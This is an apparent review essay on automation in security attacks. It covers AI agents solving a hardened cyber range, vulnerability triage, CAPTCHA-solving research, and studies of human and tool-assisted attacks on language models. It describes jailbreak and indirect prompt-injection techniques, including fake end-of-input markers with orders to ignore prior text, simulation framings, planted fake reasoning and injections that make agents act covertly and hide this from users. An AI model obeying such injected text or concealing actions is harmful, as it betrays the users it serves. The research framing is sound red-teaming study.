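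On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's medians were 15.4 hours and $168.

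The models had only the objective. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier tests. This behavior is much closer to what the usual account reserves for people than to changing a few bytes and trying again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models did this without human help and found routes that nobody had deliberately placed.

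The network was easier to attack than its builders intended. A router misconfiguration let the models make connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could skip the first stage of the break-in. One Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the network had no real users and no security staff watching it. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards. These conditions limit what the result implies for a real company. They matter less for the question of who had the ideas, because nobody told the models about the router mistake, and exploiting mistakes that defenders overlooked is a normal part of hacking.

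AISI thinks a person steering the agent could improve the results, but it did not measure this. So we know these models can plan this kind of attack alone, but we don't know how much a good hacker would still add. The November 2025 result of 32 out of 36 challenges is a poor guide to that, because the models were a year older.

### Who checks the finds, and who fixes them?

A fuzzer's findings come with a crash as proof, but an agent that reads code often produces only a written argument that a flaw exists, which somebody has to check. This checking, called triage, includes reproducing the flaw, deciding whether an attacker could use it, and looking for earlier reports of it.

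In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. By October, Anthropic's own scans had produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Anthropic says it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

Repair appeared to be slower still. By early November the public ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. VulnCheck also complains that Anthropic's new scanning service leaves the checking to the volunteers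 who maintain the software. The maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

The repair rate of about 0.6% (217 of 37,966 findings) is misleading because most of the findings were candidates that no person had reviewed, and developers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which checked VulnCheck's count against Anthropic's figures, considers part of the criticism justified and part a misreading. It adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix quietly, so the total number of repairs is unknown. Even so, the queue of more than 20,000 unreviewed candidates seems to be a real problem.

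The shortage of human time seems to have moved from finding flaws to dealing with them, at least in open-source software. This doesn't make triage creative work, because much of it is labour and the rest is judgement about a particular program and its users. The queue also doesn't prove that machines can't do triage, because Anthropic chose to have people review the candidates before trusting them, a choice the curl figures seem to explain.

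For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the security researchers Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws, varying the instructions and the amount of help. The models seldom closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked only some of the routes, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, and both companies have since released stronger models. Vadayath and colleagues mention that teams in a later DARPA contest used language models to write patches that worked. But a patch that passes its tests can still leave a way in, and a maintainer who accepts it without understanding the flaw may mark the report as fixed when it isn't.

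## CAPTCHA breaking: refining a method and redefining the task

For more than twenty years, websites have been repairing their CAPTCHAs and attackers have been breaking the repaired versions. Attackers mostly did this by improving a method they already had, but in a few cases somebody redefined the task so that attackers no longer had to overcome the difficulty the designers had built in.

### Cutting words into letters

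In a text CAPTCHA, the hard part for a program is finding where one distorted character ends and the next begins, so designers squeeze the characters together, draw lines across them or add a cluttered background.

In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) attacked 15 schemes from popular websites. Their tool, Decaptcha, cleaned up each image, split it into single characters, and identified them with a classifier trained on labelled examples. CAPTCHA designers had aimed for no more than one successful attack in 10,000 attempts. The team thought this too ambitious and counted a scheme as broken if at least 1% of the tool's answers were right. Decaptcha broke 13 of the 15 schemes by this standard, with success rates from 2% on Skyrock to 93% on Megaupload. It failed completely against Google's own scheme and reCaptcha, a service that supplies CAPTCHAs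 to other websites.

The choice of classifier hardly mattered, because reading the characters was not the hard part. Progress came from people noticing weaknesses in particular schemes. eBay's digits ran together, but there were always six of about the same width, so Bursztein and colleagues could estimate where to cut. Skyrock's letters stood out clearly to a person but had almost the same colour values as their background in the format computers normally use. When the team switched to a format closer to human colour perception, the letters became easy to separate. This was a very small shift in framing, because only the numbers describing the picture changed. The team broke seven schemes without writing a new algorithm, but the other six needed new work.

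### Leaving the cuts to the program

Three years later, Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues (2014), in *The End is Nigh*, merged cutting and reading into one step. In the older method, an attacker had to choose the cuts before finding out whether the pieces were legible. The new program proposes many possible cuts, tries to read the piece between each plausible pair, and picks the combination that is most legible overall.

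| Scheme | Hand-designed cutting, 2011 | Cutting and reading together, 2014 |
|---|---:|---:|
| eBay | 43% | 51.4% |
| Wikipedia | 25% | 28.3% |
| CNN | 16% | 51.1% |
| Baidu, 2011 version | 5% | 38.7% |
| reCaptcha, 2011 version | 0% | 22.7% |
| Baidu, 2013 version | – | 55.2% |
| reCaptcha, 2013 version | – | 22.3% |
| Yahoo | – | 5.3% |

The 2011 figures cover only the tests that Decaptcha answered, so the real improvement is probably larger than the table shows. A specialised attack could still score higher on the scheme it was built for. Other researchers had tuned a solver to the 2011 version of reCaptcha and reached 40.4%, but that solver couldn't handle CNN's scheme, whereas the 2014 program solved both without adjustment. Baidu's redesign, which replaced solid letters with hollow ones, made its CAPTCHA easier to break.

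Researchers had called merging the two steps promising almost a decade earlier, but Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues knew of nobody who had made it work on CAPTCHAs. Most of their effort went into making it practical. Early versions of the program sometimes needed nine hours for a single 12-letter CAPTCHA, and the final version averaged about six seconds.

The paper's claim to have removed every hand-made component is a little too strong. When the program misread a piece between two it had read correctly, it had no way to determine whether the cut or the reading was at fault, so a person made that judgment during training. This feedback raised the success rate by about 6.7 percentage points on average. People also worked out how to handle lines drawn across the text. After several failed attempts to erase them, the team trained the classifier to treat a bit of line as one more character,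 which raised the success rate on Baidu's 2011 version from 8.8% to 17.3% in an early test. But nobody had to study each new scheme for weaknesses any more, and Bursztein and colleagues now warn on the 2011 paper's web page that its attacks and design advice are obsolete.

Designers had little room to respond by making the text harder to read. The 2014 team gave workers on Mechanical Turk 16,000 CAPTCHAs with the letters set progressively closer together. At the spacing where the program's success rate fell to near zero, the workers' success rate also fell below 20%.

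### Listening instead of looking

Blind users can't solve a picture test, so reCaptcha also offers a recording of spoken digits. An attacker who defines the task as getting past reCaptcha, rather than recognising its pictures, can choose the easier version. *unCaptcha* (Bock, Patel and colleagues, 2017) solved 85.15% of more than 450 audio tests from live websites, in 5.42 seconds on average. Passing the audio test was enough to pass the whole system, however difficult the pictures were.

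The attack relied on free, general-purpose speech recognition services. These often transcribed a digit as a similar-sounding word, and the team compiled a list of such errors by hand. Bock and colleagues say a program could have compiled the list, so this part of the work was more laborious than creative.

A group at the 2012 Defcon hacking conference had already attacked the audio version. They solved over 99% of an earlier test and about 60% after each of two redesigns, but needed a large neural network and gigabytes of training data. Bock and colleagues used a single small rented computer. The idea of redefining the task this way was therefore several years old by 2017, but general speech recognition had since become good enough to carry it out with few resources. Google then altered the audio test, and Bock's team altered its attack. According to The Register's *Google-whisperers beat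 reCaptcha voice challenge with 90% success rate* (2019), the new attack did slightly better than the original.

### Hiring people to solve the tests

An attacker can also pass a CAPTCHA by having a person answer it. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) report that the earliest account of paid solving they could find is from September 2006. By 2010 an industry had grown up around it, in which an attacker's software sent each test to a service and a worker typed the answer.

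Advertised wages fell from as much as $10 per thousand tests in 2007 to around $0.75 in 2010, and customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand. Motoyama and colleagues bought answers from eight services over about five months, using tests from 26 sources. Seven of the services typically got 86% to 89% right, and the median answer took 14 seconds.

Software had trouble competing with paid human solvers. The operator of one solving service had tried automated solvers and called them "a big waste of time". A solver for one new type of CAPTCHA might cost $10,000 to write and be right 30% of the time. Workers paid $0.50 per thousand CAPTCHAs would be cheaper until the solver had made over 65 million attempts, and the website would probably change the test long before then. Low accuracy is also a problem because many forums block a visitor after five to seven failures. A solver that barely meets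 the 1% standard has a 5% to 7% chance of getting in within that many attempts.

Attackers redefined the task when they relayed the CAPTCHA to a stranger to solve, and this worked on nearly every scheme at once. The strangers contributed labour rather than a new idea.

The workers could also handle a new kind of test without anyone designing a method for it. Motoyama and colleagues made one that showed a dozen photographs of cats and dogs and asked, in four languages, for all the cats. The most expensive service solved 39.9% of these tests over 12 days, improving during that time. The next best solved 20.4%, and most of the rest stayed below 7%, so the cheap labour these services sold was not fully interchangeable. On another test, which asked workers to turn English number words into digits, the services averaged only 39%, presumably because many workers didn't read English.

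### Solvers for unfamiliar puzzles

Websites have largely replaced text CAPTCHAs with picture grids, sliders, rotating objects and short games, but specialised programs have beaten some of these too. Campus Technology's *New Research Confirms AI Can Exploit Image-Based CAPTCHAs, Alternatives Needed* (2024) reports that researchers solved 100% of the image tests in a widely used version of reCaptcha, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier work. They also found evidence that the system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history, as well as the image tests, to decide who was human.

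A specialised solver is easy to defeat by changing the puzzle. Qi, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *VIPER Strike* that solvers built around one test's template fail when the layout is new. Until recently, someone then had to design or train another solver.

*Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Halligan, a system that does much of this redesign by itself. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, reads the puzzle's instructions and turns them into a goal. It then describes the puzzle as a set of possible answers and searches them for the one that best meets the goal. Halligan solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types, with no examples or training for any of them. The team also ran it for a month on a service that pays people to solve CAPTCHAs, where it solved 70.6% of previously unseen puzzles. Halligan received 26 types of puzzle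 there, and the paper lists 17 that were not in the original benchmark.

Of Halligan's 1,023 failures on the benchmark, Teoh and colleagues attribute only 3.6% to misunderstanding the task. Almost half came from misjudging which candidate answer was best, and another 27.4% were near misses, such as a slider a few pixels off or a count wrong by one. The model was good at restating an unfamiliar problem but much less reliable at solving the restated version. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) also cites drops of 15.4% to 49.6% in Halligan's success rate when the team added distracting visual noise or advertising banners.

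Other researchers have measured agents that use a web browser much as a person would. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 225 puzzles of 20 types. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aimed to improve on those results by making the model write down exactly which objects are in the picture and where they are before it acts. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adopted the same 20 types but made 50,000 new puzzles, used some of them to train a small 9-billion-parameter model, and kept 4,000 for testing.

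| Puzzles | Solver | Solved by the machine | Solved by people |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Luo and colleagues, 20 types | OpenAI's o3, the best of nine models | 40.0% | 93.3% |
| The same puzzles | Sun and colleagues' system with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.8% | 93.3% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 26 types | Halligan | 60.7% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 20 types | GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4–69.2% | 94.1% |
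| The same puzzles | Small model trained on these types | 71.7% | 94.1% |

People are clearly still ahead in these tests, but the gap is probably smaller now than the table suggests. None of the models dates from autumn 2026, and Sun and colleagues used only models from 2025. The 40% that Luo and colleagues report also partly reflects the limits of the software connecting the models to the browser. According to Zhang and colleagues, this software can't perform some of the fine movements that certain puzzles require.

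Some of the low scores come from failing to submit an answer, not from poor vision or reasoning. Before training, the small model in *CaptchaArena* averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit automatically and at most 0.5% on the sixteen that require pressing a button at the end. It submitted an answer in only about a fifth of all cases. Training on 12,000 worked examples raised its overall score from 11.4% to 70.5%, and reinforcement learning added 1.2 points.

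The remaining errors are concentrated in certain puzzles. Before the reinforcement learning, the model solved 86.0% of puzzles when given five attempts at each. The repeated-tries formula would predict more than 99% if every puzzle were equally hard and every attempt independent. Four of the twenty types accounted for three-fifths of the gap between the model and people, while on four others the model did at least as well as people. Sun and colleagues found that their system struggled mainly with exact counting, precise positions and angles, and clicking in the right order. *COGNITION* (2025), which tested seven models on 18 types of real CAPTCHA, similarly found that most simple recognition tests were easy to get past and that some other types were much harder.

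### Does each new type need a new method?

It no longer needs one designed from scratch by a person, though researchers still often adapt their solvers to each type. *MCA-Bench* starts from one shared model but trains a separate solver for every category. Sun and colleagues use the same general system throughout, yet it checks its answers by altering the picture and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly, and people wrote the rules for which alterations are safe for which family of puzzles. (Turning the picture would ruin a puzzle about rotation.)

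The small model in *CaptchaArena* needs no such rules, but its main test used the types it had trained on, so the 71.7% doesn't show how it would handle a new one. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) gives better evidence. Its researchers trained general computer-using models on seven types of CAPTCHA and tested them on Halligan's 26 types without training on that benchmark. The models did slightly better than Halligan on average, and 11 to 14 points better than before the training. Halligan remained stronger on some rotation and pattern puzzles, and Zhang and colleagues note that the training made the models worse on some unfamiliar types. Even so, the models largely managed without the search framework that Teoh and colleagues designed, which suggests that models are starting to learn the general method as well.

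Where speed or cost matters, machines can also help build the specialised solvers. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* describes using a large model to solve new puzzles and label examples for training a small, fast solver. People used to label such examples, often through Mechanical Turk.

### Who chooses the channel?

Reading single characters was the first step that machines took over from people. Programs were already better at it than people in 2005, according to a study that Bursztein and colleagues cite in *The End is Nigh*. Machines took over cutting the text into characters in 2014 and interpreting an unfamiliar puzzle in 2025. They have only partly taken over exact counting and careful placement, which remain difficult for current solvers. If people supply the framing and machines the refinement, as the usual account holds, machines should have taken over counting and placement before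 interpretation.

It is harder to tell whether people or programs make the larger choice between attacking the image, attacking the audio and hiring people to solve the CAPTCHA. Xrumer, a program for posting spam on forums, has made a simple version of this choice since 2009. It can recognise which CAPTCHAs its own software can solve and send the rest to paid workers. But its developer thought of using paid workers and connected the program to the solving services, so Xrumer only applied a fixed rule. People also decided that Bock and colleagues' attack would use the audio version, and that Halligan would take a job at a solving service.

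The recent benchmarks can't show whether an agent would find such a route by itself, because they don't offer one. Zhang and colleagues' agents can take screenshots, click, type, drag and hold, but they can succeed only by solving the puzzle on the screen. The OpenAI models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network had only an objective and found their own routes to it, so it would be unwise to assume that only people can find such routes just because CAPTCHA solvers haven't had the chance.

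## How people attack language models, and the tools that help them

Breaking a CAPTCHA or fuzzing a program usually takes software, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone could attack a computer system by typing ordinary sentences. People soon posted many screenshots of their successes on Twitter and Reddit. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of these attackers in December 2022 and January 2023, before the activity had an agreed name.

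Inie and colleagues started by interviewing the people who were most active in online discussions, asked each one to recommend others, and stopped when new interviews added little. The interviewees included machine-learning engineers, a penetration tester, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds categories from the data instead of testing a hypothesis. They marked more than 2,000 passages with 265 labels, sorted the labels into 16 categories, and compared the passages about methods until they had a list of 12 strategies containing 35 techniques. One interviewee joined them as a third coder, which added expertise but also meant that an attacker helped interpret what the attackers had said.

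The interviews show what people tried and how they thought about it, but not how often it worked. They also can't show what people do better than programs, because Inie and colleagues defined the activity as manual. Most of the attackers spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack and kept no organised record of their attempts. Several compared the work to magic or alchemy. One spoke of gradient descent and of trying not to get stuck in a local maximum, which is also a problem for hill-climbing algorithms.

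### New frames, new combinations and refinements

Inie and colleagues group the strategies by type of language trick, such as rhetoric or fiction. We can also group them by how they change the search.

A few of these ideas are framing shifts, which change what the attacker takes the conversation to be. One attacker had the model act as an imaginary computer, so that when a website was missing or a tool was faulty, the attacker could declare that it worked. Another realised that when a language model plays a security guard, the guard is only a character in a story that the attacker can continue. Prompt injection depends on a similar insight, that the model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text together and has no reliable way to tell which to obey. Each shift led to a large family of candidate attacks that an attacker would probably never have found by rewording a plain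 request.

Many other techniques combine existing elements. An attacker might ask for forbidden content in the form of a poem, a game or a forum post, or pair a fake end-of-input marker with an instruction to ignore what came before. One interviewee used a grid with 10 or 20 angles of attack along one side and attributes such as race, gender and age along the other, and looked for combinations where the model failed. A program can fill in such a grid once a person has written the headings.

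At least eight of the 35 techniques are refinements. Five are changes of style, such as synonyms, capital letters or more formal language. The other three are ways of trying again: regenerating the reply, starting a new conversation, or making the output more random. Asking for slightly more at each turn of a conversation is also close to ordinary hill climbing.

A move can be a framing shift for the person who thinks of it, even though everyone else who uses it is copying. One interviewee said the whole scene was "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter", who adopted and varied one another's ideas. Another, who had written a popular collection of jailbreaks, was anxious to explain that other people had invented most of them. A professional team that had begun with academic methods ended up assembling its tools much as Twitter users did. Some attackers asked the model for suggestions,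 so machines had a small part in proposing attacks from the start.

### A competition with a concealment rule

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports figures for attacks by people from a three-week competition. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The security company Gray Swan designed the scenarios with AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. In 18 scenarios the model used tools such as email or a shop's ordering system, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots.

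As in the AgentDojo competition, the attacker controlled one piece of the text the agent would read. The attacker could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action the agent had to take. In one scenario, the attacker had to use a fake marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and omit that message from its summary.

The attack also had to stay hidden. Users usually read only an agent's final reply, so an attack is more dangerous if that reply gives no sign of it. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action. A language model then graded the final reply from 0 to 10 for concealment and sometimes for other criteria, such as whether the agent gave the user a false explanation. Most scenarios used both checks, but seven used only the program.

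Many attacks failed this extra requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply passed the second check in only about 53% of those. Its attack success rate per attempt was therefore 8.5%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%. It rarely took the action, and when it did, its reply passed only 23.7% of the time. A crude order may get an agent to act, but it can also lead the agent to mention the order to the user.

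Overall, 8,648 attempts succeeded. That is 3.2% of all attempts, including the many that participants abandoned after seeing the model's response, and 12.8% of the 67,634 they submitted for judging. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because a real attacker would usually know less about the conversation and the agent's tools.

### How much of it was invention?

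The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and about 88% of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. But if the same 50 people led in both attempts and successes, their success rate was about the same as everyone else's. They would have made nearly 4,800 attempts each, while the other 414 participants averaged fewer than 80. The most productive attackers therefore stand out more for persistence than for a high success rate, although they may also have chosen harder targets.

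The number of successes against each model rose almost in a straight line as attempts accumulated. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Böhme and Falk's finding that each new flaw took more work to find by fuzzing than the last, because they counted distinct flaws. The competition removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, so a version with one changed word counted as another success. If an attacker keeps using a technique that works with probability p, the expected number of successes after n attempts is np, which rises in a straight line. A steady stream of new techniques could produce the same line, so the line alone doesn't show whether attackers were inventing techniques or reusing them.

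Some of the lines also bend. Successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone found an effective strategy and people then reused it. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, sharp bends coincide with the discovery of templates that worked in many scenarios. People probably invented new attacks at the bends and mostly reused them along the straight stretches that followed.

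Dziemian and colleagues also looked directly for reuse. They linked successful attacks whose embeddings were very similar and kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all written by one participant using one template, which tells the model that the whole interaction is a simulation and presents a fake control panel for it. With minimal changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The idea is closely related to the imaginary computer of 2022. Applying the template to a new scenario took very little ingenuity, though creating it may have taken a lot.

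There were only five such groups, with 117 attacks between them, so near-copies used across several scenarios make up a small share of the successes. The rest weren't necessarily original, because an embedding can easily miss the same idea in different words, and the analysis left out templates reused in only one or two scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models to see which would transfer. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the most robust models exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Selection could also explain much of this, since an attack that beats the hardest target will probably beat easier ones. Participants may also have adapted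 attacks from one model to another during the competition. Whatever the explanation, a small number of attacks were far more valuable than the rest, which a simple count of successes doesn't show.

The participants' strategies had changed less since 2022 than one might expect. Language models labelled the attempts, and the researchers reduced the labels to 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, which worked in 4.3% of attempts, was to plant fake reasoning that the model might take for its own. GPT-Red's imitation of its target's reasoning belongs to the same family. Interviewees had described strategies similar to the participants' use of fake markers, fictional settings and impersonated authorities. One interviewee had predicted that attacks based on ambiguity would outlast direct orders to ignore the rules. Such orders still worked in 3.4% of attempts, slightly more than the average,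 but they were usually combined with other strategies, as the typical attempt used about four. This overlap also brings the strategies' success rates closer together, so small differences between them mean little.

### Early tools for human attackers

Much of the work is reuse and refinement, so software should be able to help with it. Researchers built tools for this before ChatGPT appeared. The models inside those tools were far weaker than today's, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show which parts of the work people first handed over to software.

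Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, paid contractors to attack a classifier meant to filter out text in which someone gets injured. An attack succeeded if such text got past the classifier. The contractors sometimes worked unaided and sometimes used a tool that helped them search. Ziegler and colleagues then trained the classifier on the failures people had found and again measured how long an attack took.

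| | Before the extra training | After the extra training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool cut the time needed to beat the classifier by about 35% before the training and 41% after it, so it was still useful against a stronger target. But contractors with the tool took longer to beat the trained classifier than contractors without it had taken to beat the original. It isn't clear from these times whether the tool gave people new ideas or only helped them carry out their own faster.

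A tool from the previous year went further and wrote the candidates. In *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), annotators had to write questions about a passage that a question-answering model would get wrong. Another model suggested questions as they worked, and they could accept, edit or reject each one, which shifted their work from inventing questions towards judging and correcting them. Across twenty experimental settings, Bartolo and colleagues found that the suggestions could make annotation over 30% faster and raise the rate at which questions fooled the target model more than fivefold. The higher fooling rate is more striking for this kind of search, because speed alone would not make the questions harder.

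In AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced in 2022, a person chose a topic, a language model generated tests on it, and the person's feedback on the results guided the next round. According to the survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), this made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs in the target model. Even then, the language model could suggest topics as well as write tests.

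*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a successor, AdaTest++, that gave people more help organising the search. It displayed topics as a tree of folders, put suggestions for new topics in a separate area, and let users mark a result as "not sure". In one example, a user is testing a program that labels sentences as positive or negative and has reached a folder on sanitation work. The program has failed four of the six tests there by labelling harmless statements about such jobs as negative. Six sentences are not much evidence, but seeing them grouped together can lead the user to suspect prejudice against an occupation and test that hypothesis with related jobs.

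None of these results distinguishes creativity from judgement or labour. A person may exercise judgement by rejecting a poor suggestion, or may do no more than click to accept a good one. The evolutionary attacker on AgentDojo has since combined drafting, scoring and selection in one program, so a machine can now do most of what the human users of these tools did.

### Turning a thousand prompts into 27,650

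Seed2Harvest, a more recent tool, uses people's work only at the beginning. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *From Seed to Harvest*. It searches for prompts that look innocent but make image generators produce violent, sexual, hateful or stereotyped pictures.

The human material comes from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people submitted such prompts along with notes on how they worked. Quaye and colleagues chose 1,000 prompts as seeds, 250 for each kind of harm, and derived seven strategies from the participants' notes: coded language, double meanings, vagueness, negation, objects that look alike, and changes to the people or places mentioned. Four language models each wrote five variants of every seed for every strategy. A program then sorted each batch of 20 by embedding and kept four dissimilar ones. This should have given 28 variants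 per seed, or 28,000 in total, but the models refused some requests, so the final number was 27,650. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing, whereas the original challenge took months.

Quaye and colleagues also ran the language models with only the seeds and with only the strategies, to find out what each kind of human material contributed. They used three automatic tools to classify the pictures. NudeNet checks for nudity, the Stable Diffusion filter checks for 17 concepts related to sex, and Q16 checks for a broader range of content that includes violence and hate.

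| Source of the prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 | Different places named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 58 |
| Models with seeds only | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 186 |
| Models with strategies only | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 130 |
| Models with both (Seed2Harvest) | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% | 535 |

(The percentages are the share of pictures that each classifier flagged as unsafe.)

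Quaye and colleagues call Seed2Harvest's success rates comparable to those of the human prompts. The averages across the three classifiers are similar, at 26% against 25%, but the rate more than doubled on the Stable Diffusion filter and fell on the other two. It fell by over a third on Q16, the only one of the three that detects harms other than sexual content. So the expansion kept producing prompts that work, but it seems to have lost some of the variety of harm in the originals.

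The comparison also put Seed2Harvest at a disadvantage, because people had already picked out every picture in the first row as harmful, whereas the last row includes whatever the image generators produced. Even in the first row, Q16 flagged fewer than one in five pictures. Many of these pictures are harmful because of what they imply about a group of people, and the scorers can miss this kind of harm. For instance, a request for a picture of Friday prayers may always produce Muslims, although other faiths also hold services on Fridays, and a nudity detector can't detect that.

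*Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026), the version presented that June, adds two more collections of prompts. Quaye and colleagues report that expansion increased the coverage of places and demographic groups about twentyfold on average, while the attacks remained about as effective as the human ones. They argue that the method amplifies what makes human testers "irreplaceable".

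### What the place names leave out

The new prompts name many more places than the old ones, but this mostly confirms that the models followed instructions and doesn't show greater knowledge of those places. The instructions told the models to swap each place for others, spread across the continents, and to add one if the seed had none. The first version also had 27,650 new prompts and only 1,000 old ones, so the new set had far more opportunities to name places.

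Quaye and colleagues also calculated the Shannon entropy of the place names,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of mentions that go to place i. Entropy is higher when there are more places and when the mentions are spread more evenly among them. It rose from 5.28 to 7.48, which is like going from about 39 equally common places to about 179. This measure corrects for a few very frequent names, but it still treats a place as nothing more than a name.

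One seed in the paper describes a woman giving birth with a male doctor present. The geographical variants make her Kenyan, Brazilian or Australian and move the hospital, but change nothing about the birth. In another example, a man and a woman from two distant countries wrestle in a rainforest on a third continent. The resulting picture counted as a failure, but it's hard to see what anyone could learn from it about any of the three places. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that some variants may rely on stereotypes and that language models trained mainly on English have a limited grasp of cultural nuance.

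People with local knowledge produce quite different material. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, where more than 500 people submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and harmful pictures. The researchers used nearly the same interface as Adversarial Nibbler, so the two collections are easy to compare, and only 83 prompts appeared in both.

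Some of the failures they found depend on facts that swapping place names would not reveal. When a Ghanaian participant asked for an Ewe surgeon, meaning a surgeon from the Ewe ethnic group, the generator drew a white man operating on a sheep. Nigerian participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because cats are locally associated with witchcraft. Others reported pictures that broke religious rules about food or showed a goddess holding the wrong instrument.

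A count of cultural references would not have shown the difference. A larger share of the Adversarial Nibbler prompts contained at least one (74% against 58%), but many of those references were about art, while the new collection had more on food, ritual and social relations. The organisers held workshops, gave weekly feedback and encouraged participants to draw on their own surroundings, so the results reflect good instructions as well as local knowledge.

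Many participants also mixed languages within a prompt. Rastogi and colleagues translated these prompts into English and ran both versions through two safety filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API. ShieldGemma passed the original wording of about 39% of the prompts it blocked in English, but it also blocked some originals whose translations it passed. With Perspective API, the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common, at 5.3% and 5.0% of all prompts. Mixing languages changes the filters' decisions, but the 39% figure overstates how reliably it works as an attack.

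A machine can add more cultural detail to prompts if people supply the right material. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of symbols, gestures and practices that are offensive in a particular region but look ordinary elsewhere. A language model drafted the entries from reference works such as catalogues of extremist symbols. Each entry needed at least two independent sources and approval from two student researchers for that region, at least one of them a native speaker. One model then wrote everyday scenes around each entry and checked them for accuracy, and people reviewed the results. This produced 10,709 prompts.

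Jang and colleagues had a language model rate how harmful these prompts were, first with no cultural instructions and then in the role of an expert on the region. Without the role, it rated the harm 0.82 points lower on average on a scale of 0 to 10, although the ratings were about the same for prompts whose harm is obvious anywhere. The role came with a general description of the region but never explained the symbol in the prompt. The model therefore seems to have learned many of the meanings already but not to have used them without the role. Adding the role partly solved this problem, which was more one of framing than of missing knowledge.

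Because the method requires two sources, it can only cover harms that somebody has already written down. The researchers could include the association between cats and witchcraft only if they found it documented twice, whereas the participants in Nigeria recognised it when they saw the picture.

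## People and automated attackers on the same targets

Tools such as AdaTest and Seed2Harvest mix human and machine work, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. Researchers can separate the two by giving people and automated attackers the same targets and comparing the results. In 2024 people easily beat the automated attackers. By October 2026 people were losing almost every contest. The change is real, but the scores make it look more sudden than it was because researchers counted success in very different ways.

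### Conversations against single messages

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), a team led by the data company Scale AI had people attack language models protected by recent defences. The human attackers got harmful answers to more than 70% of the test requests and did better than six automated attacks. The makers of the defences had reported success rates below 10% for automated attacks.

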